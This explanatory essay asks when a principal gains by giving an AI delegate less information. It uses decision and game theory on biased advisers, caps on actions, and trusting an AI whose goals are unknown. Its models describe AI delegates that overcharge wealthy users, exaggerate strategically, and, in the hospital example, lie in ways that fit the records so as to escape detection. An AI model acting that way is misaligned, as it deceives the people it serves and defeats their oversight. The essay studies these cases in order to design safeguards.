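# When a principal should prefer a less-informed AI delegate

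## What does it mean for a delegate to be less informed, and how could that help?

Delegation means giving someone else a task and some of the authority to carry it out. People delegate to lawyers, brokers and travel agents, and increasingly to AI systems that read, plan and act for them. Anyone who delegates has to decide how much information the delegate gets. More information usually helps the delegate do better work, but in some cases a person does better with a delegate that knows less. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers have each analyzed some of these cases.

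Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to book a flight to Chicago for a meeting. If the assistant sees only the request and the list of fares, it knows little about what the user needs. If it can also read the user's inbox, it may learn that the meeting has moved to the afternoon, which helps it choose a flight. But it may also find investment statements, from which it can infer that the user is rich. In an example from *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026), a user wanted the most affordable fare. The agent recommended a $91 economy ticket without access to the user's data and a $601 business-class ticket with it.

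### Principals, delegates and what separates them

The *principal* (here, the traveller) is the person or organisation the delegate acts for, and whose interests count when comparing outcomes. The *delegate* is the agent, human or AI, that advises the principal or acts in the principal's place. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) count the transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability as part of delegation, not only the division of a job into parts. That transfer is why the delegate's preferences matter.

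A delegate is *misaligned* if, in at least some cases, it prefers a different action from the one the principal would want with the same information. An assistant that books a late flight because it has read about a delay is not misaligned if the traveller would make the same choice knowing about the delay. Misalignment doesn't require intent; a consistent tendency to choose more expensive tickets than the traveller would want is enough. It can also be partial. Suppose the traveller would pay for a changeable ticket whenever the chance of a meeting overrunning is above 30%, but the assistant would do so only above 50%. They disagree only when the chance is between 30% and 50%. Xu (2024), in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, calls such a range the disagreement interval.

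*Discretion* is the set of actions the delegate is free to choose from. The traveller might let the assistant buy any fare on the site, buy only fares under $200, or just draw up a shortlist.

A *less informed* delegate receives a noisier or coarser version of the same information, with its reasoning ability unchanged. For example, a calendar that is sometimes out of date is noisier than an accurate one, and "afternoon" is coarser than "3:40 p.m." Many everyday comparisons don't fit this definition. An assistant that sees only the calendar is neither more nor less informed than one that sees only the inbox, because neither view is a noisier or coarser version of the other.

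Being less informed is different from being *less capable*, which means being worse at finding or using information. A weaker model given the traveller's whole inbox can still see the investment statements. It will probably also be worse at everything else, whereas withholding information can remove one fact without reducing the delegate's skill. But how informed a delegate is depends on everything it can work out, and a capable one can often reconstruct what the principal left out. Blocking a field marked "income" does not make an assistant less informed about income if it can work out the figure from the emails.

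What a delegate is allowed to do is also separate from what it knows. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three quantities that affect whether a principal should delegate: the accuracy of the delegate's beliefs, how close its values are to the principal's, and its reach, meaning the acts available to it. A principal can change reach without changing information, for instance by letting an assistant read everything but buy nothing. This restriction protects the principal less than it seems to. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies to AI a distinction that the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole drew between formal authority, the right to decide on paper, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information. If an assistant selects five flights and a traveller approves one, the traveller keeps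 formal authority, but the assistant has already narrowed the options.

### Why an aligned delegate should know as much as possible

The baseline for this question is a result from the statistician David Blackwell. If a delegate shares the principal's goals, revises its probabilities correctly in light of evidence, and then picks the action with the highest expected payoff, it never does worse, on average, with a more informative signal.

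Suppose the traveller's meeting is equally likely to end on time or overrun, and the assistant can book either the early flight or the late one. The right flight is worth 1 to the traveller and the wrong one 0. Without more information, the assistant can only guess, so its expected payoff is 0.5. If it reads an email thread that points to the right flight 90% of the time and books accordingly, its expected payoff rises to 0.9.

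Now suppose a faulty filter sits between the thread and the assistant and reverses one message in four at random, whatever the truth. The assistant then gets a correct message with probability 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7, so it earns 0.7. Economists call this *garbling*, which means randomly replacing each message from the better signal, with odds that depend on the message but not on the true state. Forgetting and rounding are both forms of garbling.

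No strategy can make the filtered signal worth more than the clean one, because an assistant with the clean signal can run the filter itself. It could reverse the message one time in four, act on the result, and earn exactly 0.7. The better-informed assistant can therefore follow any plan the less-informed one can, as well as others. If it picks the plan that is best for the traveller, it cannot do worse. The same argument works with more than two flights and with payoffs other than 1 and 0.

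Blackwell also proved the converse, which is harder. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, calls one source of evidence more informative than a second if, whatever actions are on offer, any expected loss attainable with the second is also attainable with the first. He proved that, with two possible states, the less informative source must be a garbling of the more informative one, but left the general case open. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof of the general result and removed the restriction to a finite number of outcomes. So garbling is the only change that every well-reasoning decision maker would count as a worsening. If neither version of what a delegate sees is a garbling of the other, some tasks would favour one version and some the other.

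Even when extra information can't make a decision maker worse off, it may not make them better off. The textbook *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) has an exercise in which a decision maker gets two independent readings, each right 75% of the time. Acting on one reading earns 0.75. With two, the readings agree in 5/8 of cases and are then right 90% of the time. In the other 3/8 they conflict, and the decision maker has a 50% chance of being right. The second reading therefore adds nothing, because 5/8 × 0.9 + 3/8 × 0.5 is also 0.75.

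The second reading becomes valuable when the stakes change. Suppose a non-refundable ticket is worth 1 if the meeting ends on time and −4 if it overruns, while not booking is worth 0. After one favourable reading, the ticket is worth 0.75 − 1 = −0.25 on average, so a sensible assistant doesn't book. Two favourable readings raise the probability of ending on time to 90%, which makes the ticket worth 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. This happens 5/16 of the time, so the average gain is about 0.16. A principal rarely knows in advance which facts will matter, which is a reason to give an aligned delegate all of them.

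All this assumes that the principal can rely on the delegate's beliefs. Herrmann and colleagues give a case where that is justified. There are two equally likely states and two options. One option pays 1 in the first state and −1 in the second, and the other does the reverse. The delegate gives 80% to the first state when it is true, and 90% to the second when that is true. A principal who chooses alone expects 0. A principal who delegates expects 1, because the delegate always thinks the true state is more likely and so picks the option that pays 1. But to be willing to hand over *every* possible decision, the principal needs what the philosopher Kevin Dorst and colleagues call total trust, which few real delegates will have earned. Total trust requires that when the principal learns that the delegate expects at least a certain amount from an option, the principal comes to expect at least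 that amount too.

### Three ways information can hurt the principal

The statistician Leonard Savage's case for free information was that "the person is free to ignore the observation," a line Wheeler quotes in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*. When a principal hands the decision to a delegate, that freedom passes to the delegate. It protects the principal only if the delegate wants what the principal wants, nobody else behaves differently because the delegate is informed, and the delegate can actually ignore what it has seen. If information leaves the principal worse off, leaving aside the time and resources needed to gather and read it, at least one of those conditions must have failed.

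The imitation argument ranks plans by the delegate's payoff, but the delegate's goals may differ from the principal's. An extra fact makes more plans possible, and a misaligned delegate may pick one that the principal would rather have ruled out. For example, an assistant can't show rich travellers more expensive flights if it can't tell which travellers are rich. More knowledge doesn't always make a biased delegate worse for the principal, but Xu proves that, for one class of decisions, the principal's payoff from delegating sometimes falls as the delegate's signal improves.

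Other parties may react to what the delegate knows, and perfect alignment doesn't prevent that. Wheeler uses an example from the game theorist Martin Osborne that can be retold with a delegate and a counterpart. There are two equally likely states. The delegate can play safe or take one of two gambles, each of which succeeds in only one state. The counterpart can cooperate or be cautious.

- If the counterpart cooperates, safe play gives each side 2. The right gamble gives the delegate 3 and the counterpart nothing, and the wrong gamble gives both sides nothing.
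- If the counterpart is cautious, it gets 1 for certain, and the delegate gets at most 1.5.

A delegate that doesn't know the state expects 1.5 from gambling against a cooperative counterpart, so it plays safe. The counterpart can count on that and cooperates, and both get 2. If the delegate learns the state and the counterpart knows it has, the counterpart expects it to take the winning gamble every time. The counterpart therefore turns cautious, and the delegate gets at most 1.5. The principal loses because the counterpart knows the delegate is informed. If the delegate had learned the state in secret, the counterpart would have kept cooperating and the delegate would have received 3.

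Used cars are a familiar example. Buyers who know that the dealer can tell good cars from bad ones refuse to pay more than a bad car is worth, so sales of good cars collapse. Certifying the cars helps, and in principle it would also help if dealers knew no more about the cars than buyers do.

Finally, the delegate may be unable to set aside what it knows, or to give it the right weight. Whitmeyer (2023), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, gives the example of a decision maker who can do nothing, for a payoff of 0, or take a gamble that gains 20 in a good state and loses 30 in a bad one. The states are equally likely, and the gamble is worth taking only if the probability of the good state is above 60%. A mildly encouraging signal should raise that probability from 50% to about 56%, so the right choice is still to do nothing. A decision maker who overreacts raises it to 62.5%, gambles,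 and loses 1.875 on average. The encouraging signal comes up eight times in nine, so having the information lowers the average payoff from 0 to about −1.67, even though the decision maker's goals are sound and nobody else is involved.

Underreaction does less damage. Someone who moves only halfway from their starting belief to the correct one is never worse off with some information than with none, but they can be worse off with more information than with less. In the same gamble, such a person earns about 4.58 with one of Whitmeyer's detailed signals and 5 with a coarser version of it. Bayes' law, the standard rule for revising probabilities, guarantees that more information is never harmful and sometimes useful, but no rule that distorts correct beliefs in a fixed way, however mildly, can guarantee this.

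The principal also does not have to be sure that the delegate misuses evidence. In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth argues that people who are merely uncertain whether they will update correctly can be rationally required to turn down free and relevant information. A principal who cannot tell how an AI will handle a vivid but irrelevant detail is in much the same position.

### What a principal can withhold from an AI, and how

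Different kinds of information expose the principal to different risks:

- Facts of the case, such as a colleague's diagnosis when the AI is supposed to give an independent second opinion.
- Facts about the user, such as income, health, politics or past purchases.
- Secrets useful to outsiders, such as a password or the most the user would pay.
- Whether the task is a test, meaning any cue that separates an evaluation from real use.

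A principal, or the company that supplies the AI, can withhold them at several points:

- Context: leave the material out of the text that the model receives with the request.
- Memory: erase or partition what the system carries over from earlier sessions.
- Tools: refuse or filter the calls by which the system searches an inbox, a database or the web.
- Sandbox: run the system in a computing environment cut off from outside data, networks or systems.
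- Training data: remove the material before the model learns from it.

A user can often change context, memory and tool access from one task to the next. The developer controls the training data, and removing information from it affects every user, including those whose tasks need that information.

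## When does more knowledge make a biased delegate worse?

A principal who knows exactly how a delegate is biased may still have to decide how much to tell it. (A principal who can't tell whether the delegate is aligned at all has a separate, harder problem.) Suppose a traveller knows that an assistant favours changeable tickets too much but reasons correctly from the information it has. Extra knowledge can make this assistant better or worse for the traveller, depending largely on what it is allowed to do with that knowledge.

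### Yes-or-no decisions

The assistant decides whether to buy a changeable ticket, which is worth 1 to the traveller if the meeting overruns and −1 if it doesn't. If the probability of overrunning is p, the ticket is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, so the traveller wants it only when p is above 0.5. But the assistant buys it whenever p is above 0.3. At the start p is 0.2, so neither would buy.

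In Xu's model, the probabilities between 0.3 and 0.5 form the disagreement interval. The delegate also has private information, here a batch of emails, which moves p either up or down. The two possible values must average out to the starting 0.2, weighted by how often each comes up. Compare three assistants:

- Poor emails move p to 0.12 or 0.28. Neither value reaches 0.3, so the assistant never buys and the traveller gets 0.
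- Middling emails move p to 0.1 or 0.4. The higher value comes up one time in three. The assistant then buys a ticket worth 2 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.2, so the traveller averages about −0.067.
- Good emails move p to 0.05 or 0.8. The higher value comes up one time in five, and the ticket is then worth 0.6, so the traveller averages 0.12.

Each assistant is better informed than the one before in Blackwell's sense, because its lower probability is lower and its higher probability is higher. Yet the second assistant is the worst of the three, because it learns just enough to buy a ticket the traveller wouldn't want. The first never learns enough to act on its bias. The third learns enough that its bias no longer matters, since the traveller would make the same choice as the assistant at both 0.05 and 0.8.

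The damage is greatest when the emails move p just past the assistant's own threshold. If the middling emails moved p to either 0.1 or just over 0.3, the higher value would come up about half the time and the traveller would lose about 0.4 on each purchase, for an average of −0.2. Making the emails slightly more informative, so that the higher value rose from just below 0.3 to just above it, would therefore lower the traveller's average payoff from 0 to −0.2.

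Xu proves that this kind of loss can occur when, before the delegate's private information arrives, both sides would choose the action that the delegate likes less. The traveller's case fits, since both sides start out not buying. More information can also hurt from other starting points, although Xu says in the proof that it never does. Suppose p starts at 0.4, so that an assistant with no emails always buys and the traveller gets −0.2. If the assistant has emails that move p to 0.25 or 0.45, it buys three times in four and the traveller averages −0.075. If the emails instead move p to 0.05 or 0.45, the assistant is better informed, but it buys seven times in eight and the traveller averages −0.0875. The traveller does better with either of these assistants than with one that has no emails, but worse with the better-informed of the two.

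In Xu's model, delegation beats deciding alone only if the delegate's two possible beliefs fall on opposite sides of the disagreement interval. The delegate must choose a different action depending on what it learns, and the principal would have to agree with each choice given the same information. The two beliefs must therefore be further apart than the interval is wide, but that is not enough. The middling assistant's beliefs are 0.3 apart and the interval is only 0.2 wide, yet delegating to it doesn't beat deciding alone, because one of the beliefs falls inside the interval.

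A traveller who knows how good the emails are can, however, refuse to delegate to the middling assistant and get 0. With that option, the three payoffs become 0, 0 and 0.12. Xu proves that, in general, a principal who is free to take the decision back never loses when the delegate becomes better informed. The loss falls on principals who have to delegate. Xu's example is rules that require a human to make the final call, because in that paper the delegate is a person with private knowledge and the principal designs an algorithm to help. Someone who hands an AI hundreds of small purchases a week is in a similar position, since reviewing each one would defeat the purpose of delegating. To know when to take the decision back, the principal must also know the delegate's bias and the quality of its information, as Xu assumes.

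Even a principal who can take decisions back may want to share less. In Xu's model, the principal controls a prediction that both sides see, and sometimes does better by keeping it as accurate as possible in one direction and making it less accurate in the other. The prediction alone then doesn't make up the delegate's mind, so the delegate stays willing to take the principal's preferred action when its private evidence supports it.

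### Asking a biased expert, or letting it decide

Suppose a company uses an AI system to work out how much server capacity to buy. The right amount is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and the company's loss is the square of the gap between what it buys and the right amount. The AI knows the right amount exactly but always prefers to buy 0.1 more, and its loss is the square of the gap between what the company buys and that higher target. Economists call this the uniform-quadratic case. Without any information about the right amount, the company should buy 0.5, and its average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083.

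The company could try to solve this by asking the AI. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes what happens when an expert can send any message at no cost and the listener cannot verify it, which economists call cheap talk. If the company took every figure at face value, the AI would add 0.1 to each. The company would then start discounting the figures, the AI would add more, and no exact figure would be believable. The paper shows that vague messages can still be believable. In equilibrium, the expert in effect reports only which of several intervals contains the truth. Kono and Kandori (2021) later found errors in part of the original proof and supplied a correct one, so the theorem still holds.

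In the server example, the most informative equilibrium has two messages, "low" for amounts under 0.3 and "high" for everything else. The company buys 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high", the midpoints of the two intervals. An AI that sees exactly 0.3 would like 0.4, halfway between 0.15 and 0.65, so it doesn't care which message it sends. It prefers "low" below 0.3 and "high" above, so it has no reason to lie.

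A third message won't fit, because the AI will report honestly at each boundary only if each interval is longer than the one below it by four times the bias, here 0.4. Three such intervals would need a total length of more than 1.2, and the range is only 1. With two intervals, the company learns only whether the answer is above 0.3, even though the AI knows the exact answer. The average loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12 = 0.0308.

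Alternatively, the company can let the AI decide how much to buy. It will always buy 0.1 too much, for a loss of 0.1² = 0.0100, about a third of the loss from asking. Wouter Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) proves more generally that a principal should hand over control rather than ask for advice, as long as the conflict of interest isn't too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. In the server example, delegation is best for any bias up to about 0.29, and above that the company should ignore the AI and buy 0.5. The paper also shows that keeping a veto usually leaves the principal worse off, unless the conflict is extreme.

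The company does a little better by letting the AI buy any amount up to a cap. Lowering the cap helps when the AI would have bought too much at the cap, and hurts when the company needed that much or more. The two effects balance when the cap equals the average right amount across the cases where it binds. Semenov (2012), in *Delegation to a potentially uninformed agent*, states this rule for the mirror-image case of a delegate that wants too little. Here the rule gives a cap of 0.9, which binds whenever the right amount is above 0.8. The company then loses 0.0100 in the 80% of cases where the cap doesn't bind and 0.0033 on average in the rest, or 0.0087 overall. No other menu does better for a delegate that certainly knows the state.

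### Ignorance needs a short menu

Now suppose the company shows the AI only which fifth of the range contains the right amount. The AI can tell 0.25 from 0.45, but it can't tell 0.25 from 0.35.

If this AI is free to act, it buys the midpoint of the fifth plus 0.1. The company loses 0.0100 from the bias, as before, and another 0.0033 on average because the AI doesn't know where in the fifth the right amount lies. The total loss is 0.0133, so the AI's ignorance makes the company worse off. This always happens when the bias is constant and the delegate is free to act, because the delegate adds the same amount to its best guess however good the guess is.

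But suppose the same AI only advises. It reports a fifth, and the company buys that fifth's midpoint: 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. If the AI has seen that the right amount is in the second fifth, it expects that amount to be 0.3 and would like to buy 0.4. An honest report leads to 0.3 and an exaggerated one to 0.5, each 0.1 away from what it wants. If the AI reports honestly when it is indifferent, the company loses only 0.0033. Letting the AI choose among the five midpoints has the same result.

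| What the AI knows | What it may do | Company's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| The exact amount | Advise | 0.0308 |
| The exact amount | Buy any amount | 0.0100 |
| The exact amount | Buy any amount up to 0.9 | 0.0087 |
| The exact amount | Choose among the five midpoints | 0.0113 |
| Which fifth | Buy any amount | 0.0133 |
| Which fifth | Advise, or choose among the five midpoints | 0.0033 |

Coarse information alone produces a larger loss than free delegation (0.0133 against 0.0100), and so does the five-item menu alone (0.0113). But using both cuts the loss by two-thirds.

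The result also holds without the tie. If the company shows the AI only which quarter of the range holds the right amount, the quarters' midpoints are 0.25 apart and the AI strictly prefers to tell the truth. The loss is then 0.0052, lower than under any arrangement in the table with a fully informed AI. In general, the intervals must be at least twice as wide as the bias for the AI to be willing to tell the truth. When intervals exactly twice as wide as the bias divide the range evenly, the loss is a third of the loss under free delegation.

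Ivanov (2010), in *Informational control and organizational design*, proved the general result that a principal who can restrict the precision of the expert's information, without seeing that information, does better by asking a less informed expert than by delegating to a perfectly informed one. This reverses Dessein's ranking. Ivanov also found that restricting information and delegating can be substitutes or complements, depending on how far the principal controls the expert's discretion.

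A coarsely informed expert tells the truth when a fully informed one wouldn't because it can't tell apart the cases within an interval. A fully informed AI that sees 0.39 knows that the value is at the top of its fifth, and would much rather the company bought 0.5 than 0.3. The coarsely informed AI has to weigh that case against 0.21, where 0.5 would be far too much. *Dynamic Information Revelation in Cheap Talk* (Ivanov 2015) gives this as the reason a principal can use finer intervals than a fully informed expert would honestly report. Other economists had shown before 2010 that a listener can gain by limiting an expert's information, and Ivanov (2010) showed that the gain can be large enough to beat delegation.

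The yes-or-no ticket fits the same pattern. Plain ignorance could help the traveller because a yes-or-no decision already limits the assistant to two options, and its bias can do harm only if it changes the choice. A delegate that can fine-tune its action can let its bias affect every decision.

All this assumes that the AI really is ignorant. Suppose the company offers the five midpoints, expecting the AI to know only which fifth of the range contains the right amount, but the AI has worked out the exact amount from other data. If the right amount is 0.15, the AI wants 0.25, so it picks 0.3 instead of 0.1. The company's average loss rises from 0.0033 to 0.0113, more than if it had let the AI buy whatever it liked. The same happens if the AI only advises and the company keeps taking its reports at face value.

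The company can do better still if it can release information to the AI in stages. Ivanov's 2015 paper proposes a fixed series of tests with falling cutoffs. The first test shows whether the right amount is above 0.99, the next whether it is above 0.98, and so on. The AI sees each result privately and reports it, and the first "yes" settles how much the company buys. After a true "yes", the AI would like the company to buy more, but it can no longer claim a higher amount, so it gains nothing by hiding the result. After a true "no", it knows only that the right amount is lower. A false "yes" would risk buying far too much, so the AI prefers to wait and learn more. With a bias of 0.1, the company can run fine-grained tests down to 0.4 and then one last test at 0.2. The AI still reports every result honestly, and the average loss falls to about 0.0013.

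Ivanov's example is weapons procurement. Congress sets the budget, while the military knows more about the weapon and tends to want to spend more. To find the highest temperature at which the weapon works, Congress would specify a series of field tests at falling temperatures and require a report after each one.

Ignorance can also help by leaving an expert with fewer possible lies. *Authority and Specialization under Informational Interdependence* (Habermacher, 2022) models a firm that designs two products, both of which depend on the same two attributes. A manager with a yes-or-no signal about each attribute can misreport the pair in three ways, while a manager with only one signal has one possible lie. Some managers who would lie if they had both signals will tell the truth if they have only one, so headquarters gains by cutting off information that it doesn't expect the manager to reveal.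 In a related model of policy advice, *Advice and Competence* (2025) finds a trade-off between getting advice more often and getting more informative advice, which sometimes leads a leader to prefer advisers of limited competence.

### Limiting information versus limiting actions

A principal who distrusts a delegate can restrict what it knows or what it may do. *Persuasion Meets Delegation* (Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk, 2019) proves that these two problems have the same mathematical structure. In both, the principal picks a set of points on a line. The points are the actions the delegate may take if the principal is limiting actions, or the boundaries of the intervals the delegate can tell apart if the principal is limiting information. For every problem of one kind, the paper constructs a problem of the other kind in which each set of points is worth the same to the principal, up to a change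 of scale, so the same set solves both.

The proof uses a third problem, which a used car can illustrate. A buyer with private standards is deciding whether to buy the car. The seller offers a menu of tests, each of which shows whether the car's quality is above some cutoff, and the buyer picks one test and buys if the car passes. The menu limits the buyer's actions, since the buyer can only choose a cutoff that is on it. But the menu can also be seen as a limit on information, because the buyer would make exactly the same purchases if the seller simply said which two neighbouring cutoffs the car's quality lies between.

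The matching problem describes a different delegate, because its payoffs swap the roles of actions and states. For any *given* delegate, limiting what it knows and limiting what it may do generally lead to different behaviour. Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk give an example in which the state is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the delegate wants its action to match the state. If the delegate learns only whether the state is above 1/3, it chooses 1/6 or 2/3, the midpoints of the two ranges. If it instead sees the exact state but may choose only 1/6 or 2/3, it switches from 1/6 to 2/3 at 5/12, halfway between them. So when the state is between 1/3 and 5/12, the less-informed delegate chooses 2/3 and the fully informed one chooses 1/6.

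A principal can put the switch at 1/3 only by limiting information and at 5/12 only by limiting actions. In the server example, limiting actions alone reduces the loss only from 0.0100 to 0.0087 at best, and no limit on information reduces it below 0.0100 while the AI is free to act.

Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk apply their theorem to one limit on actions, a cap that a regulator sets on a monopolist's price without knowing the monopolist's costs. The best cap is looser, meaning higher, if the firm can shut down, because a cap that drives the firm out of the market eliminates all the benefit from trade, whereas a somewhat wrong price loses only part of it.

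The best limit also changes if the principal can't tell whether the delegate has learned anything, a case Semenov studies. In the server example, an AI that knows nothing would buy 0.6, which is 0.1 more than the company would want with no information. A cap of 0.9 doesn't prevent this. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the AI is uninformed, the best menu leaves out amounts between about 0.54 and 0.66, as well as those above 0.9. An uninformed AI then buys 0.54 (if ties go the company's way), while an informed one loses only a few options that it would seldom have used. Semenov finds that, in general, a delegate that might know nothing should have fewer choices than one that certainly knows the state.

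### Do informed experts really mislead?

The case for a less informed adviser is strongest if a well-informed one would tell the principal very little. Crawford and Sobel's theory predicts that biased advisers will reveal little, but people in experiments often reveal more. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, tested a version of the problem with 466 participants at the University of Amsterdam, half as managers and half as workers. Each pair had to choose project A, B or C. Only the worker knew which of four states they were in. The table gives the manager's points first and the worker's second.

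| State | Project A | Project B | Project C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80, 80 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 0 | 100, 100 | 0, 0 |
| 3 | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 100, 100 |
| 4 | 120, 10 | 80, 80 | 10, 120 |

In states 1 to 3, the manager and the worker wanted the same project. In state 4, the manager wanted A, the worker wanted C, and B was a compromise. The first three states were always equally likely, and the chance of state 4 was 25%, 40% or 60%, depending on the session. In one block of 20 rounds, the worker sent a message and the manager chose the project. In another, the worker chose from whichever projects the manager allowed. After that, managers could pick either arrangement. Participants changed partners at random every round, so they couldn't build up a reputation with one person.

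If workers pursue only their own points, the manager should allow fewer projects as conflict becomes more likely. With a 25% chance of state 4, the best menu is all three projects, which gives the manager 72.5 points on average. At 40% it is A and B, which gives 70 points, and at 60% it is A alone, which gives 82.7. Managers did allow fewer projects as the chance rose, averaging 2.6, 1.9 and 1.7. Their caution was justified, because when they allowed all three projects and state 4 came up, workers took C between 75% and 87% of the time.

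Advice was more informative than the simplest theory predicts. A worker in state 4 always has a reason to claim that it is state 3, which prevents most communication in an equilibrium where nobody randomizes. At 25% and 40% conflict, the worker's message should distinguish only state 1 from the rest, and at 60% it should reveal nothing. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof measured how closely messages tracked the true state, on a scale from 0 to 1. Theory predicted 0.56, 0.56 and 0 at the three conflict levels, but the measured values were 0.74, 0.70 and 0.67.

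Workers weren't selfless. They nearly always told the truth in states 1 to 3, where they lost nothing by it, but in state 4 they disclosed the conflict, or at least declined to give information or advice, only 2%, 7% and 12% of the time. The wording of the message made some difference. At 40% conflict, workers who could only make statements about the state told the truth 15.7% of the time in state 4, compared with 2.5% for those who could only recommend a project.

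Allowing players to randomize closes part of the gap between theory and behaviour. At 25% and 40% conflict, this adds an equilibrium in which a worker in state 4 sometimes claims state 2 and sometimes state 3, and the manager follows a claim of state 3 only some of the time. The predicted scores are 0.78 and 0.70, close to the observed scores. But no such equilibrium exists at 60% conflict, where standard theory predicts that messages reveal nothing.

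One possible explanation is that a few managers believe whatever they hear. Suppose most managers respond to a claim of state 3 by choosing A, and a worker in state 3 can get 10 points by claiming state 2 instead. If more than one manager in ten is credulous, the honest claim earns more than 10 points on average, so even a purely selfish worker will make it. The evidence for this is thin, though, because separate tests of participants' honesty and credulity barely predicted their behavior in the main game, with correlations of around 0.1.

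Managers mostly preferred to listen and decide for themselves. They delegated in 37%, 35% and 29% of rounds as conflict became more likely. When some of them later had to choose between listening and giving the worker all three projects, they delegated 15% of the time at a 40% chance of conflict and 6% at a 60% chance. At 40%, listening also earned them more than delegating. At 60%, both arrangements earned them less than always choosing A would have, even though the worker's messages were informative.

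These results weaken the case for a less informed adviser when interests usually coincide, because the principal can then learn a lot from a fully informed one. They are much weaker evidence about a delegate with a constant bias, like the AI in the server example that always wants 0.1 more capacity. That AI would gain from a little exaggeration almost every time, whereas the adviser in the experiment lost nothing by telling the truth in three states out of four.

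The experiment also couldn't show whether ignorance would have helped, because every worker knew the exact state. But we can work out from the payoffs what a self-interested worker would do with less information. Suppose the chance of conflict is 25% and the worker can't tell state 1 from state 4. If the manager allows only A or B, a worker who sees "1 or 4" expects 45 points from A and 40 from B, and so chooses A, which is what the manager wants in both states. The manager then averages 77.5 points, compared with 72.5 from the best menu for a fully informed worker and 74.1 from the equilibrium with randomized messages. If the manager allows all three projects, the same worker gambles on C, and the manager's average drops to 52.5.

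At 40% conflict, this plan backfires even with the short menu. State 4 is now twice as likely as state 1, so a worker who can't tell them apart chooses B. The manager gets 54 points on average, compared with 70 from a fully informed worker with the same menu.

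## How much should a principal tell an AI whose goals are unknown?

A principal who knows an AI's bias can predict how the AI will use a piece of information. Often, though, the principal has to decide how much to reveal before knowing whether the AI is on its side. Fudenberg and Liang (2025) study this problem in *Friend or Foe*, using a medical example.

### What the AI can claim

A hospital (the principal) is deciding which patients should get a risky treatment, such as cardiac ablation for an irregular heartbeat. Treating a patient who needs the treatment is worth 1, treating one who doesn't is worth −1, and not treating is worth 0. The hospital therefore treats a patient if the chance that they need it is at least 50%. It knows from past records what share of patients need the treatment, but not which ones.

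The hospital can let an AI use one more attribute of the patients, such as the timing of their episodes. The hospital knows how many patients have the attribute but not how it relates to needing treatment, which the AI does know. The AI reports what share of patients need treatment among those with the attribute and among those without it. The hospital then treats everyone in a group if the share reported for that group is at least half.

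An aligned AI reports the truth. A misaligned AI in this model wants the hospital to do as badly as possible, but it also wants to avoid detection, so its report has to fit the records. If 40% of all patients need treatment, the shares it reports for the two groups must average to 40%.

For each attribute the hospital might reveal, the best case is that the AI is aligned and the attribute is as useful as the records allow. The worst case is that the AI is hostile and the attribute relates to need in whatever way lets the AI do the most damage.

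Suppose 40% of patients need treatment, and the attribute splits patients into a group of 40% and a group of 60%. If the hospital tells the AI nothing, the hospital treats nobody and gets 0. In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment. The AI reports this, and the hospital treats that group and gets 0.4.

In the worst case, the smaller group again contains exactly the patients who need treatment, but the AI reports that nobody in that group needs it and that two-thirds of the larger group do. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report fits the records and the hospital can't detect the lie. The hospital treats the whole larger group, none of whom need it, and gets −0.6.

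If the hospital gives the best case a weight of w, revealing the attribute is worth 0.4w − 0.6(1 − w), which is positive only if w is above 0.6. Fudenberg and Liang suggest that w can represent the probability that the AI is aligned. That interpretation works only if the attribute is helpful whenever the AI is aligned and dangerous whenever the AI is hostile.

### Capping the harm

The hospital can also reveal an attribute that only a few patients have, say 1%. To get the other 99% treated, the AI would have to report that at least half of them need treatment. That would be at least 49.5% of all patients, but the records show that only 40% need it. So the AI can influence the treatment of only the 1% with the attribute. The hospital loses 0.01 if the AI is hostile and none of them need treatment, and gains 0.01 if it is aligned and all of them do.

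This cap works even if the hospital doesn't know what the attribute means medically. It also works if the hospital reveals several rarer attributes, as long as together they mark no more than 1% of patients.

A larger marked group raises the possible gain and the possible loss equally, until the group reaches 20% of patients. At least half of the patients the hospital treats must appear to need treatment, so if 40% of patients need it, the AI can get at most 80% treated. Once the marked group reaches 20%, the unmarked group is small enough for a hostile AI to get all of it treated instead of the marked group.

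| Share of patients marked | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| Just under 20% | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| 20% | 0.20 | −0.40 |
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.50 |
| 40% | 0.40 | −0.60 |

When 20% of patients are marked, the worst case is that they all need treatment and the AI has the other 80% treated instead. A quarter of that 80% need it, so the hospital gets 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4.

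Fudenberg and Liang call the first row the *distrust point*, the last row the *trust point*, and "just under 20%" the *hedge point*. Hedging has half the best-case gain of full trust and a third of the worst-case loss. If the hospital can hedge, it should choose full trust only when the best case has a weight above 2/3. It should hedge when the weight is between 1/2 and 2/3, and tell the AI nothing when the weight is below 1/2. At a weight of 0.65, full trust is worth 0.05 on average and hedging is worth 0.06. The cutoff of 0.6 applies only if the hospital cannot hedge.

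An attribute with more than two values wouldn't help. The hospital can always merge the values into two groups that let an aligned AI do just as well, and merging them leaves a hostile AI with fewer possible lies.

### Where to withdraw trust first

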